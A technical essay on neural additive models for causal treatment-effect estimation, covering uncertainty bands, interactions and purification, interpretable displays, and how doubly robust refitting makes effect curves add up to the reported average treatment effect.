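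The imbalance comes from how Hill built the benchmark. Curth and van der Schaar (2021) explain in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* that the benchmark leaves out the treated children of non-white mothers but keeps the corresponding controls. As a result, the originally randomised data resemble an observational study, and some controls have no comparable treated children. Where such controls are common, the treated curve depends on a few children or on extrapolation.

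A chart needs separate data bars for each arm because the precision of the estimated difference depends on how the children are split between arms. For example, two ranges of birth weight might each contain 100 children, with a standard deviation of 10 points in scores among similar children. In a range with 50 children in each arm, the standard error of the difference in means is $10\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 2$ points. In a range with 5 treated children and 95 controls, it is 4.6 points.

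Separate bars still can't show whether combinations of covariates are missing. If the nurse's and doctor's ratings agree for all treated patients but differ for some controls, the treated curves are subject to concurvity, though the control curves may not be. The plug-in estimate also needs treated predictions for the controls whose ratings differ. Those predictions depend on how the treated fit happened to divide the effect between the two ratings, so concurvity affects the estimated ATE as well as the curves.

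### What the bands measure

The uncertainty bands in published plots can look alike but measure different things. If all the networks in an ensemble are trained on the same data, the spread of their curves shows how much a curve depends on the random start of training. A hundred networks could all show nearly the same bend because of three unusual babies in the data, and a new sample would then give a different curve. Training each network on a resampled dataset, much as Park and colleagues do for their stability score, would make the spread include variation from sampling too.

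Caron and colleagues construct their dropout bands by treating the outputs with different units switched off as approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of curves that remain plausible given the data and the prior assumptions. The width of the band depends on the dropout rate, which the analyst chooses, and at a fixed rate the band need not shrink as it should when the sample grows. Because the band describes variation around one trained network, it may also miss a quite different set of curves that fits equally well.

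Bouchiat and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which is also Bayesian. They train the network, replace it with a linear approximation around the fitted parameters, and work out how tightly the data determine those parameters. For covariate $j$, the variance of the curve at $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f_j(x)\big) \approx J_j(x)^\top \Sigma_j\, J_j(x)$$

where $J_j(x)$ measures how much the curve at $x$ moves when each parameter changes, and $\Sigma_j$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the parameters. The band is usually narrow where there are many observations and wide where there are few. The method also estimates from the data how strongly to shrink each curve towards zero. In a simulation with a covariate that had no effect, the ordinary NAM gave it a jumpy curve that followed the noise, and the Laplace version correctly gave it a flat one.

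These bands leave out the uncertainty that concurvity causes, because the method sets the covariance between different covariates' networks to zero. Bouchiat and colleagues explain this choice with an example of two unknown numbers whose sum should be 20. The data determine the sum well, but not each number. Each has a standard deviation of about 7 when the other can vary, and about 1 when the other is held fixed. They prefer the smaller standard deviation because they don't want a curve's band to widen just because a constant could move to another curve.

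This is reasonable for constants, but the same arithmetic applies to the slopes of two nearly identical covariates. The data determine the sum of the slopes but not how it is split between them, so the band around each curve could be several times too narrow. A narrow band around the flat bicarbonate curve, for example, would show only that the model doesn't need bicarbonate once it has the anion gap. Bouchiat and colleagues acknowledge that the curves may in fact depend strongly on each other, and suggest adding a joint network for such pairs.

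A newer method samples whole models instead. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, use the S-shaped steps of the earlier sum-to-zero network but treat the number of terms and the covariates in each term as unknown. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes adding, deleting or changing a term, and accepts or rejects each proposal based on the data and the prior. Every sampled model has centred curves. On several real datasets, they report more stable curves and better uncertainty estimates than those from other neural networks of this type.

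In principle, this method handles concurvity better. Some of the sampled models could use the doctor's score and others the nurse's rating, which would make the bands around both curves wide. But the algorithm has to move between these two kinds of model, and that may take a long time when every model in between fits worse.

Centring removes the average effect from the curves, so none of these bands is a confidence interval for the ATE. Suppose ten refits of the drug study all gave the same centred curves, but with effect intercepts ranging from 2 to 6. The bands would have zero width, even though the average benefit would be quite uncertain. In contrast, the three fits with the nurse's rating gave very different curves but an ATE of about 4 each time.

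The band can also be wrong for the centred curve. Bouchiat and colleagues subtract the mean from the curve but leave the band unchanged, which treats the mean as known. If the plausible curves differ only in height, centring each one separately would reduce the band's width to zero, while their band would stay wide. With an ensemble, dropout or sampled models, the analyst can centre every curve before computing the band. An interval for the ATE has to come from the effect intercepts, for instance by refitting the model on many resampled datasets and recording the intercept each time.

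## What is lost when covariates act together?

A birth-weight curve can be consistent across ten refits and still be wrong for most children. Suppose the services helped light babies a lot in poor families and very little in rich ones. A sum of single-covariate curves could not represent this interaction, which is a joint contribution of two or more covariates. The infant benchmark shows how a NAM handles an interaction, because the true effect is known for every child.

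### Two versions of the benchmark

Hill's simulation has several versions, called response surfaces. In surface A, the outcomes are linear in the covariates and the services add 4 points for every child, as Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025) point out in *causalKANs*. The true effect intercept is therefore 4 and every true centred curve is flat, so any slope in a fitted effect curve is an error.

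Surface B is harder. Curth and van der Schaar give its formulas:

$$\mu_0(x) = \exp\big((x + a)\,b\big), \qquad \mu_1(x) = x\,b - \omega$$

Here $x\,b$ is a weighted sum of the covariates, with the weights in $b$ drawn at random for each run. Hill's offset $a$ adds 0.5 to every covariate, and the constant $\omega$ makes the average effect among the treated children equal to 4. The treated mean is a sum of single-covariate terms, but the control mean isn't, because the exponential of a sum is a product. The effect is the difference between the two means, so it isn't such a sum either. A log link would make the control mean additive, but the effect is a difference in test-score points, and on that scale the covariates still interact.

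Suppose only two covariates matter, both with a weight of 0.4. The effect is then

$$\tau(x) = 0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - \omega - e^{0.4(x_1 + x_2 + 1)}$$

If $x_2 = 0$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the effect by $0.4 - (e^{0.8} - e^{0.4}) = -0.33$. If $x_2 = 2$, the same step changes it by $0.4 - (e^{1.6} - e^{1.2}) = -1.23$, nearly four times as much. If $x_2 = -2$, the effect rises by 0.07. A NAM has one curve for $x_1$, so it gives this step the same change whatever $x_2$ is. If half the children have $x_2 = 0$, the other half have $x_2 = 2$, and $x_2$ is unrelated to $x_1$, the best single value is the average, −0.78, which is wrong for every child in the data.

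The size of the problem varies a lot between runs. Each covariate has a 40% chance of a non-zero weight, so a typical run has about ten active covariates, which form 45 pairs. Across 100 runs, Curth and van der Schaar found that the standard deviation of the true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. In the mildest runs the effect is almost the same for everyone, so flat curves would be nearly correct, while in the most extreme runs the exponential dominates.

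In their preprint, Chen and colleagues don't say which surface they used for their plots, only that the simulated part of the data follows Hill's 2011 paper. Surface B is more likely, since Curth and van der Schaar describe it as the popular choice, but this is a guess. If they used surface A, every slope in the figure is a mistake, whereas with surface B a slope may be a fair average of effects that differ between children. Even a perfect fit to surface B would leave out some of those differences.

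### The price in accuracy

Chen and colleagues fitted their model with additive networks and with unrestricted ones, which can represent interactions. These are the mean absolute errors in the ATE that they reported in 2022, for the versions that include the weighted correction:

| | Infant data | ACIC 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive networks | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Unrestricted networks | 0.18 | 0.32 |

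The additive version's error is about 60% larger on the infant data (0.29 versus 0.18) and about 45% larger on ACIC 2018, a competition benchmark that combines real birth records with simulated outcomes. The loss on the infant data is modest in absolute terms. If the true average effect is about 4 points, the error rises from between 4% and 5% of that effect to about 7%.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio for ACIC. The competition has 63 simulation settings, and Chen and colleagues picked only a few datasets at random, with 5,000 or 10,000 people each. Another draw could contain stronger or weaker interactions. The ratio also compares two versions of one method from 2022, so it doesn't show how much newer models lose by being additive.

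A more basic limitation is that the table reports errors only in the ATE, which can be accurate even when the curves are not. An error of 0.29 therefore doesn't show that the curves are nearly right.

### A good average from wrong effects

The two-covariate example shows this. Let the four combinations of $x_1$ (0 or 1) and $x_2$ (0 or 2) be equally common in both arms, and set $\omega$ so that the ATE is 4. The table compares the true effects with those of the best additive model. The errors are rounded.

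| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | True effect | Additive model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.91 | 5.13 | +0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.57 | 4.35 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.88 | 3.65 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.64 | 2.87 | +0.22 |
| **Mean** | | **4.00** | **4.00** | **0** |

The additive model gets the average treatment effect (ATE) exactly right even though it is wrong about every child. When a model has a free constant in each arm and minimises squared error, its errors average to zero over the children in that arm. If both arms have the same mix of covariates as the whole sample, the errors also average to zero over the whole sample, so the ATE is correct however strong the interaction is.

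When the arms differ, the errors no longer have to cancel. If the effects stay the same but nearly all children with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ got the services, the control arm has very few of them. The untreated means of the other three groups are 1.49, 2.23 and 3.32. The control curves will fit those three almost perfectly and predict $2.23 + 3.32 - 1.49 = 4.05$ for the fourth group, whose true mean is 4.95. The estimated effect for that group is 0.90 too high, and since a quarter of the children belong to it, the estimated ATE is about 4.22 instead of 4. An unrestricted network could learn something from the few untreated children in the group, but an additive network's prediction for them depends mostly on the other three groups. Interactions therefore distort the estimated ATE most in observational data, where the arms usually differ.

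The same gap between average and individual accuracy appears in experiments by Almodóvar and colleagues, who report each method's error in the ATE and its root mean squared error in the effects of individual children. On surface A, a pair of ordinary networks, one per arm, had an average ATE error of 0.24 and an individual error of 0.90. All the true effects there are 4, so most of the 0.90 is spurious variation in the networks' estimates. On surface B, the best ordinary network missed the ATE by 0.25 and the individual effects by 2.00. These networks can represent interactions, so their errors have other causes, such as the small sample. An additive model is subject to those causes too, and has further error because it cannot represent interactions.

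More data won't necessarily help. Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland (2026), in *B-SLIM*, tested a model whose treatment effect consists of straight lines and products of two covariates. In one simulation the true effect followed a steep S-shaped curve, which the model can't represent. These are the results when the untreated outcome had its simpler form:

| | 250 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
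| Typical error in the ATE | 0.217 | 0.054 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true ATE | 97% | 97% |
| Typical error in individual effects | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true individual effect | 91% | 42% |

As the sample grew, the model's estimate of the ATE kept improving, but its uncertainty shrank around a line that was wrong. A NAM could have learned the bend that the line missed. However, it has the same problem when the missing part is an interaction, because its bands then shrink around the wrong curve.

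### Pair terms and how to make them unique

The obvious remedy is to let the model include some functions of two covariates:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \hat\tau_0 + \sum_j d_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} d_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

A heatmap can show each pair term $d_{jk}$, with one covariate on each axis and colour for the contribution. Twenty-five covariates form 300 pairs, so in practice the model includes only the few that improve the fit most.

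Pair terms bring back the problem that centring was meant to solve, in a worse form. A function of two covariates can contain a function of one of them, so a pair term can swallow a whole curve. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, give a neat example:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2)$$

The two sides are the same function, but the curve of $x_1$ rises in the left-hand version and falls in the right-hand one. If $x_1$ averages zero, both curves are centred, so centring doesn't determine which one to draw. A doctor who looked only at the curves could conclude that a higher $x_1$ goes with a larger benefit or a smaller one, depending on which version was drawn.

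The solution is to require that a pair term contain nothing a single curve could express. For every fixed value of one covariate, the term must average zero over the other. This is one of the conditions of functional ANOVA, a way of splitting a function into a constant, single-covariate curves, pair terms and so on. The procedure that enforces it is called purification, and it works like this:

1. At each value of $x_1$, average the pair term over $x_2$. Subtract that average from the pair term and add it to the curve of $x_1$.
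2. Do the same with the two covariates swapped.
3. Centre the curves and move the constants to the intercept.

If the covariates are independent, one pass is enough. In the example, $x_2$ averages zero, so the pair term on the right-hand side, $x_1(x_2 + 2)$, averages to $2x_1$ over $x_2$. Moving this average into the curve for $x_1$ gives $-x_1 + 2x_1 = x_1$ and leaves $x_1x_2$ as the pair term, so the result matches the left-hand side.

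Purification can change a chart completely. In the two-covariate version of surface B, a model could store all the variation in the pair term and leave both curves flat, so the chart would seem to show that neither covariate matters by itself. After purification, the curve of $x_1$ falls by 0.78, the curve of $x_2$ falls by 1.48, and the heatmap has four cells of plus or minus 0.22. The cell values are the additive model's errors with their signs reversed, because the purified pair term is exactly what an additive model leaves out.

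The averages in these steps depend on who is being averaged over. Park, Kim and Kim treat the covariates as independent for this purpose, whereas Patinier and colleagues use the way the covariates actually occur together. Each choice gives a unique answer, but the answers differ. Take the effect $X_1 + X_1X_2$, where both covariates are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If we treat them as independent, the curve of $X_2$ is flat. Patinier and colleagues instead get

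$$d_2(x_2) = \frac{\rho\,(x_2^2 - 1)}{1 + \rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.4(x_2^2 - 1)$, a U-shape. But the effect is not U-shaped in $X_2$ for any patient. It rises linearly with $X_2$ for a patient with $X_1 = 1$ and falls linearly for one with $X_1 = -1$. The U appears because patients with a high $X_2$ mostly have a high $X_1$, so their effect rises with $X_2$, while those with a low $X_2$ mostly have a low $X_1$, so their effect falls with $X_2$.

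A plain NAM fitted to a large randomised trial would produce the same U-shaped curve, because this is the closest a sum of curves can get to the true effect. A doctor might take it to mean that patients with intermediate values of $X_2$ benefit least and look for a biological reason. The curve correctly describes part of how the effect varies across these patients, but it doesn't show how one patient's estimated effect would change if only $X_2$ were different.

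As the correlation approaches 1, the pair term shrinks to zero, because either covariate can then replace the other. This situation is close to concurvity, which purification doesn't remove.

### What the reader has to look at instead

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 include interactions while trying to keep the model readable. Most of them predict outcomes instead of effects, so using them for effect curves would take some extra work. The table shows what a doctor would see for $x_1$ in the two-covariate example with each kind of display, if the underlying model had learned the effect perfectly.

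| Display | What it shows for a step in $x_1$ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Curve and purified heatmap | A fall of 0.78, to be corrected by the heatmap |
| Several curves for $x_1$ | A fall of 0.33 if $x_2 = 0$ and of 1.23 if $x_2 = 2$ |
| One curve with bounds | A fall of somewhere between 0.33 and 1.23 |
| List of coefficients | $4.91 - 0.33x_1 - 0.51x_2 - 0.45x_1x_2$ |
| Formula | $0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - \omega - e^{0.4(x_1 + x_2 + 1)}$ |
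| One averaged curve | A fall of 0.78 |

Heatmaps are the hardest plots to add up. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a bicycle rental example in which a model with pair terms describes the influence of the hour of day with one curve and seven heatmaps. No single plot shows the hour's full influence, and a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per covariate.

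The paper's alternative is to give a covariate several curves, each for a region defined by simple rules about the other covariates. The hour gets one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a broad hump around midday. This closes 83% of the accuracy gap between a plain additive model and one with pair terms. On 24 datasets, the model needed about eight more curves than a plain additive model. Participants in a 25-person study answered questions more accurately from these plots than from heatmaps. The study was small and covered only prediction charts, but it is one of the few to test whether people can read them.

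The regions have sharp edges, which is a drawback for a smooth surface like B. When $x_2$ crosses the threshold, a child moves from one curve of $x_1$ to the other, and the contribution of $x_1$ jumps although $x_1$ hasn't changed. The plots mark these hidden jumps with a dotted line. The method centres a covariate's curves jointly, because centring each one separately would erase the gap between them. But joint centring doesn't fully determine the gap, since part of it can move into a step in the curve of $x_2$. If the two arms had different regions, with four per covariate in each arm, the difference between the arms could have up to 16 per covariate, so it would be better to fit the regions to the treatment effect directly.

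**Bounds** take up less space. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives each covariate several small networks and weights them according to the other covariates. For each value of a covariate, the plot shows the highest and lowest contributions from any of its networks, with people's actual contributions scattered in between. In one simulation, the outcome followed a wave in $x_1$ that was upside down for half the people. A NAM averaged the two waves into a nearly straight line, while the bounds showed both. On the Californian house prices, the method had a typical error of 0.451, compared with 0.572 for a NAM and 0.443 for boosted trees.

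Xiong and colleagues also measure how additive the fitted model is. For each covariate they compute how much of the variance in its contribution, $o_j$, depends on the covariate's own value, and then average over the covariates. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the division stable, the share for one covariate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[o_j \mid x_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(o_j)}$$

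This number is 1 if a single curve fully describes the covariate's contribution to the effect. In the two-covariate example, it would be about 0.6 for $x_1$ if the model assigned the whole interaction to $x_1$. Showing such a number beside each panel would be an easy way to warn readers that a curve may be incomplete.

Bounds describe real differences between people, so they shouldn't narrow as the data grow, even though they look just like an uncertainty band. A doctor also can't tell from the bounds where a given patient lies between them. Subtracting the bounds of the two arms doesn't give the bounds of the effect, because the patient with the highest contribution in one arm may not have the highest in the other.

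With **coefficients**, there are no curves at all. B-SLIM, the model tested by Balci and colleagues, uses a flexible set of decision trees for the untreated outcome and a plain formula for the effect:

$$\tau(x) = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} \beta_{jk}\, x_j x_k$$

The infant data take up 27 columns in this format, which gives up to 351 pairwise products, but the method shrinks most coefficients towards zero. The reader gets a list of the remaining coefficients, each with an interval. On surface B, the method's typical error in the individual effects was 1.739, compared with 1.720 for a method that uses trees for the effect too. Pairwise products can therefore apparently approximate the exponential fairly well.

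The model is limited to straight-line relationships when the other covariates are held fixed. In the S-curve simulation, this distorted the size of the effects much more than their order. With 3,000 people, the model still ranked patients almost perfectly, slightly better than the trees did. That may be good enough for deciding whom to treat first, though not for telling a patient how large an effect to expect. Balci and colleagues also compute Shapley values, which give each covariate half of every product it takes part in. A covariate's share then depends on the patient's other covariates, so Shapley values no longer match the centred curves.

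**Formulas** can be more compact than any chart. Almodóvar and colleagues use Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which consist of learned one-dimensional curves whose sums feed into further curves. After training, they delete the unimportant curves and replace the rest with simple functions, such as polynomials or exponentials, as long as the prediction error stays within a set limit. With one layer, the result is an additive model that can be plotted as before. With two layers, the network can add $0.4x_1$ and $0.4x_2$ and pass the sum through an exponential, as surface B requires.

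The networks didn't do especially well on that surface. The best one had a typical error of 2.64 in the individual effects, against 2.00 for the best ordinary network. On surface A they did better, with 0.62 against 0.68. The paper plots only the additive version and leaves charts for deeper networks to future work. A statistician can check a formula with an exponential of ten covariates, but I doubt many doctors could see from it which of their patients benefit most.

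Nobody knows in advance which covariates act together. In SCAN, the model of Park, Kim and Kim, each building block learns which covariates to combine during training, and the program purifies the result afterwards. This makes very large problems manageable, such as using 12,502 gene-expression variables to predict how breast cancers respond to treatment, which isn't the same as estimating a treatment effect. The method can also find groups of three or more covariates that act together, which an ordinary heatmap can't show. A surface-B run with ten active covariates has 120 possible triples.

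Finally, an analyst can use an unrestricted model instead of a readable one and draw **averaged curves** from it. *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a scheme in Beijing that gave out discounts on food deliveries. The coupons raised daily spending by 12% on average, but the standard deviation of the estimated individual effects was more than twice the average effect. The paper estimated the effects with a causal forest and then plotted accumulated local effects. To make such a curve, an analyst divides a covariate's range into short intervals and computes how much the estimated effect for each person in an interval would change from one end of it to the other, with the person's other covariates held fixed. The analyst then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages along the range.

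The accumulated curves look just like NAM curves, with one line per covariate, and the estimates behind them can contain any interaction. But averaging hides the interactions again. For the effect $X_1 + X_1X_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, the accumulated curve of $X_2$ is $0.25(x_2^2 - 1)$. This is shallower than the U that Patinier and colleagues would draw, but it still doesn't match any individual patient's curve. In Beijing, extra out-of-pocket spending first rose with the number of local businesses and then fell. The turning point could be quite different for rich and poor customers, and a single curve wouldn't show this.

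## Do the curves add up exactly to the reported effect?

Agarwal and colleagues call a NAM's plots an exact description of how it computes a prediction, not just an explanation, and Chen and colleagues make the same claim about "how NAMs estimate the ATE". Computing a prediction from a trained NAM takes little more than addition. Estimating an ATE also requires choosing an estimator, and the one Chen and colleagues recommend contains a term that appears in none of the curves.

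### When the sum is exact

For predictions, anyone can check the claim by hand. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with two applicants for credit. Each small network works as a lookup table that takes the applicant's value of one covariate, such as the length of their credit history, and returns a number. Adding these numbers and the bias, then applying the link function if there is one, gives exactly the model's prediction.

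The curves can also add up exactly to a treatment effect. Suppose the model has no link function, the reported ATE is the plug-in estimate, and the analyst centred the curves over the sample used for that estimate. If the page shows the effect intercept and every covariate's curve, a reader can rebuild any child's estimated effect by adding the heights of the curves at that child's covariate values to the intercept. These effects average to the reported ATE. This also works for an ensemble if the reader uses the average of its curves, because a single blue line describes only one member.

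Readers can't rebuild the effect by adding the curves in the infant chart by Chen and colleagues, because it shows only selected covariates and its caption gives no intercept. If two of the missing curves reach 0.5 and 0.3 points, a rebuilt effect can be off by 0.8 points. Printing the other panels and the intercept would fix this, but the choice of estimator is a harder problem.

### A term that no curve shows

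Chen and colleagues test their NAM with and without what they call weighted regularization. It reduces the mean absolute error in the ATE from 0.39 to 0.29 on the infant data and from 0.53 to 0.46 on ACIC 2018, and Chen and colleagues kept it in the version published in 2023. It changes the two predictions for child $i$ to

$$\tilde Y_i(1) = \hat Y_i(1) + \epsilon\,\frac{n}{n_1}\,w_i, \qquad \tilde Y_i(0) = \hat Y_i(0) - \epsilon\,\frac{n}{n_0}\,w_i$$

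Here $\hat Y_i(a)$ is the sum of the curves for arm $a$, $w_i$ is the child's energy-distance weight, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the treated and control arms. The coefficient $\epsilon$ is a single number learned together with the network.

The term has a sensible purpose. If the network predicts scores that are too low for treated children and about right for the others, the best $\epsilon$ is positive, which raises the treated predictions and lowers the control ones. At the best value, the weighted mean residual (recorded score minus prediction) is the same in both arms:

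$$\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{A_i=1} w_i\big(Y_i - \tilde Y_i(1)\big) = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{A_i=0} w_i\big(Y_i - \tilde Y_i(0)\big)$$

To see what this does to the effect, subtract the control prediction from the treated one. Since $n_1 + n_0 = n$,

$$\tilde Y_i(1) - \tilde Y_i(0) = \sum_{j} d_j(x_{ij}) + \epsilon\,w_i\left(\frac{n}{n_1} + \frac{n}{n_0}\right) = \sum_{j} d_j(x_{ij}) + \epsilon\,w_i\,\frac{n^2}{n_1 n_0}$$

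The weights add up to $n_1$ in the treated arm and $n_0$ in the control arm, so the average weight is 1. Averaging over all the children therefore gives

$$\hat\tau_w = \hat\tau + \epsilon\,\frac{n^2}{n_1 n_0}$$

The infant data have 139 treated children and 608 controls, so the factor is $747^2/(139 \times 608) \approx 6.6$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the reported ATE is 0.33 points higher than the effect intercept of the curves, which is more than the method's average error of 0.29. The factor is 4 when the arms are equal in size and about 11 when a tenth of the people are treated.

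Chen and colleagues don't report the fitted $\epsilon$, but their errors hint at its size. If the average error falls by 0.10, the estimates from the two versions must differ by at least 0.10 on average. Part of that difference may come from changes in the curves, because the extra term also changes what training minimises.

An analyst could make the ATE add up by printing the shift as a separate line, with 3.70 from the curves and 0.33 from the correction giving 4.03 in total. The individual effects still wouldn't add up, because each child's shift depends on the child's weight. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, a child with a weight of zero has no shift and a child with a weight of 3 has a shift of about 1 point.

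The correction can give different effects to babies with identical covariates, which is odd. In the balancing example with eight invented babies, birth weight is the only covariate, and it is the same for all four heavy babies. The curves therefore give each of them an effect of 4 points. The heavy baby who got the services had a balancing weight of 2, and the three who didn't had balancing weights of 2/3 each. The factor is $64/16 = 4$, so with $\epsilon = 0.25$ the correction shifts each baby's effect by exactly its balancing weight. This raises the effect to 6 points for the treated heavy baby and to 4.67 for the untreated ones.

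No function of the covariates can produce two different effects for the same covariate values, so extra heatmaps wouldn't help either. A new patient has no weight, because the weights exist only for people in the sample. In this version the weights also depend on the test scores, because training fits the weights together with $\epsilon$. That gives up an advantage Huling and Mak saw in energy balancing.

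### The same gap in doubly robust estimates

The correction is a relative of a standard one. As *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) writes it, a doubly robust method gives each person the value

$$\hat\varphi_i = \hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \left(\frac{A_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)} - \frac{1 - A_i}{1 - \hat\pi(X_i)}\right)\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{A_i}(X_i)\big)$$

where $\hat\pi(x)$ is the estimated probability of treatment for people with covariates $x$. This value is a pseudo-outcome. It consists of the predicted difference plus the person's residual, multiplied by a weight that is large if people like them rarely end up in their arm. The average of the pseudo-outcomes is the doubly robust estimate of the ATE, which I will write as

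$$\hat\tau_{DR} = \hat\tau + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{A_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)} - \frac{1 - A_i}{1 - \hat\pi(X_i)}\right)\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{A_i}(X_i)\big)$$

According to *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation*, a doubly robust estimate still approaches the true effect as the sample grows if either the outcome model or the treatment model is wrong, but not if both are.

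A NAM needs this protection when covariates interact. In the two-covariate version of surface B, almost all children with high values of both covariates were treated. The control curves underestimated that group's untreated score by 0.90, which raised the plug-in estimate of the ATE from 4 to 4.22.

Suppose 1 in 20 children in the group went untreated. Their residuals average 0.90, and each child has a weight of 20, so together they represent the whole group. The group is a quarter of the sample, so the correction term is $-0.90/4 \approx -0.22$, and the doubly robust estimate is 4.00. The curves still add up exactly to 4.22, the estimate that the analyst has replaced with this better one.

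The residuals should come from people whose data were not used to fit the prediction models. Rodriguez, Lehmann and Diaz-Ordaz (2026) explain in *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* that residuals from the training data may be too small to correct the bias. If a flexible network nearly reproduced its training data, for example, the residuals would be close to zero and would correct almost nothing. The usual solution is cross-fitting, in which the analyst divides the sample into parts and computes the pseudo-outcomes in each part with models fitted to the other parts.

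### Fitting the curves to the pseudo-outcomes

The curves can be made to match the doubly robust estimate by fitting them to the pseudo-outcomes. The general method is the DR-learner, which the statistician Edward Kennedy analyses in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020). It first fits models of the outcome and the treatment, then computes the pseudo-outcomes, and finally regresses them on the covariates. Any regression method will do for the last step, including a NAM with one output per covariate and a free intercept $c$. Training then minimises

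$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat\varphi_i - c - \sum_{j=1}^{p}\tilde d_j(x_{ij})\Big)^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $c$ is zero, so the residuals of this second regression add up to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\varphi_i - nc - \sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde d_j(x_{ij}) = 0$$

Each centred curve adds up to zero over the sample, so the double sum disappears and

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\varphi_i = \hat\tau_{DR}$$

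The effect intercept is now the doubly robust estimate of the ATE. The curves add up to each person's estimated effect, and the average of those effects is the reported ATE.

The refit can change the curves' shapes as well as the intercept. For the surface-B example with four equally common groups, the two charts would show the following.

| | Two arm curves, subtracted | Refit to pseudo-outcomes |
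|---|---|---|
| Effect intercept | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Step in $x_1$ from 0 to 1 | −0.33 | −0.78 |
| Step in $x_2$ from 0 to 2 | −1.03 | −1.48 |

The right-hand column is the best additive summary of the true effects, though it still leaves out the interaction. The left-hand column mostly describes the three groups with plenty of untreated children.

Analysts already do this with straight lines where a NAM would fit curves. In the Beijing coupon study, Chen, Li and colleagues regressed doubly robust scores, rather than the causal forest's own estimates, on customers' characteristics, because errors in the forest's estimates don't cancel and would bias the summary. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes such a linear fit as a valid and interpretable summary when the full CATE is too hard to estimate precisely.

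In a randomised trial, the method has a further advantage. Karlsson, De Bartolomeis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials Leveraging External Data*, show that when the probability of treatment is known, the regression aims at the true CATE whatever outcome model the analyst uses, as long as the model comes from separate data. A bad outcome model makes the curves noisier without pulling them towards the wrong answer. (If the true CATE isn't additive, a NAM can still only approximate it.)

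In observational data, errors in the two first-stage models affect the DR-learner mainly through their product. Kennedy proves that the DR-learner's mean squared error exceeds that of an ideal version, fitted with both potential outcomes known, by at most a constant times the product of the two models' squared errors. If each squared error is 0.1, the product is 0.01. In one of his simulations, the DR-learner also had much smaller errors than fitting a separate model to each arm and subtracting one from the other, since the errors of both models carried over into the difference.

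However, the pseudo-outcomes are noisy. Untreated children in the rare group have an average pseudo-outcome of about −14, although the group's true mean effect is 2.6. The group's average is right only because the treated children's pseudo-outcomes average 3.5 and there are 19 times as many of them. In a sample of a few hundred children, a handful of values near −14 could distort a curve. A NAM that can follow sudden jumps in a prediction may therefore need much stronger smoothing when it is fitted to pseudo-outcomes.

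### What would break the equality

The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, at least for the intercept. Neural network training usually ends before that point, because analysts stop it once the error on held-out data no longer improves.

Insurers know this problem well because they lose money when premiums are too low on average. *The Balance Property* (2026) says that a fitting procedure has the balance property if its average prediction equals the average outcome in the data used for fitting. Linear regression with squared error has this property, as *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) notes, but networks trained by stochastic gradient descent don't.

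*From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) corrects each network after training by rescaling its predictions, then averages ten corrected networks. For effect curves, shifting the intercept is safer. If the fitted effects average 0.5 and the doubly robust estimate is 1, rescaling would double the height of every curve. If the fitted effects average −0.5, rescaling would also turn every curve upside down.

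A penalty on the intercept can break the equality too, because it shrinks the intercept towards zero. If training adds $0.05c^2$ to the mean squared error and the doubly robust estimate is 4, the fitted intercept is $4/1.05 \approx 3.81$. A penalty on the curves doesn't break the equality, because it leaves the derivative of the loss with respect to the intercept unchanged.

Sample splitting can also break the equality, depending on how the fits are combined. Rodriguez and colleagues pool the pseudo-outcomes from all the parts and run a single second regression, which keeps the equality. *Causal inference through multi-stage learning and doubly robust deep neural networks* (2024) fits one network to each half of the data and averages the two. Suppose the halves of a drug study have mean severities of 2.8 and 3.2, the fitted slopes are −1.2 and −0.8, and each intercept matches the mean pseudo-outcome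 in its own half. Over the whole sample, where the mean severity is 3, the first fit averages 0.24 less than its intercept and the second 0.16 more, so the averaged fit is 0.04 too low. Kennedy's optional version with three rotated samples has the same small flaw.

In all of these cases, the analyst can correct the total after training by centring the final curves over the whole sample and setting the intercept to the mean of all the pseudo-outcomes. This works for any curves, even flat lines, so a chart that adds up is no evidence that its shapes are right.

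### Yes-or-no outcomes

With a log-odds link, the curves can add up exactly to the effect on the log-odds without giving the change in risk a doctor wants. A treatment that lowers everyone's log-odds of death by 1 has flat effect curves and an effect intercept of −1, but it cuts a 50% risk by 23 percentage points and a 5% risk by only 3.

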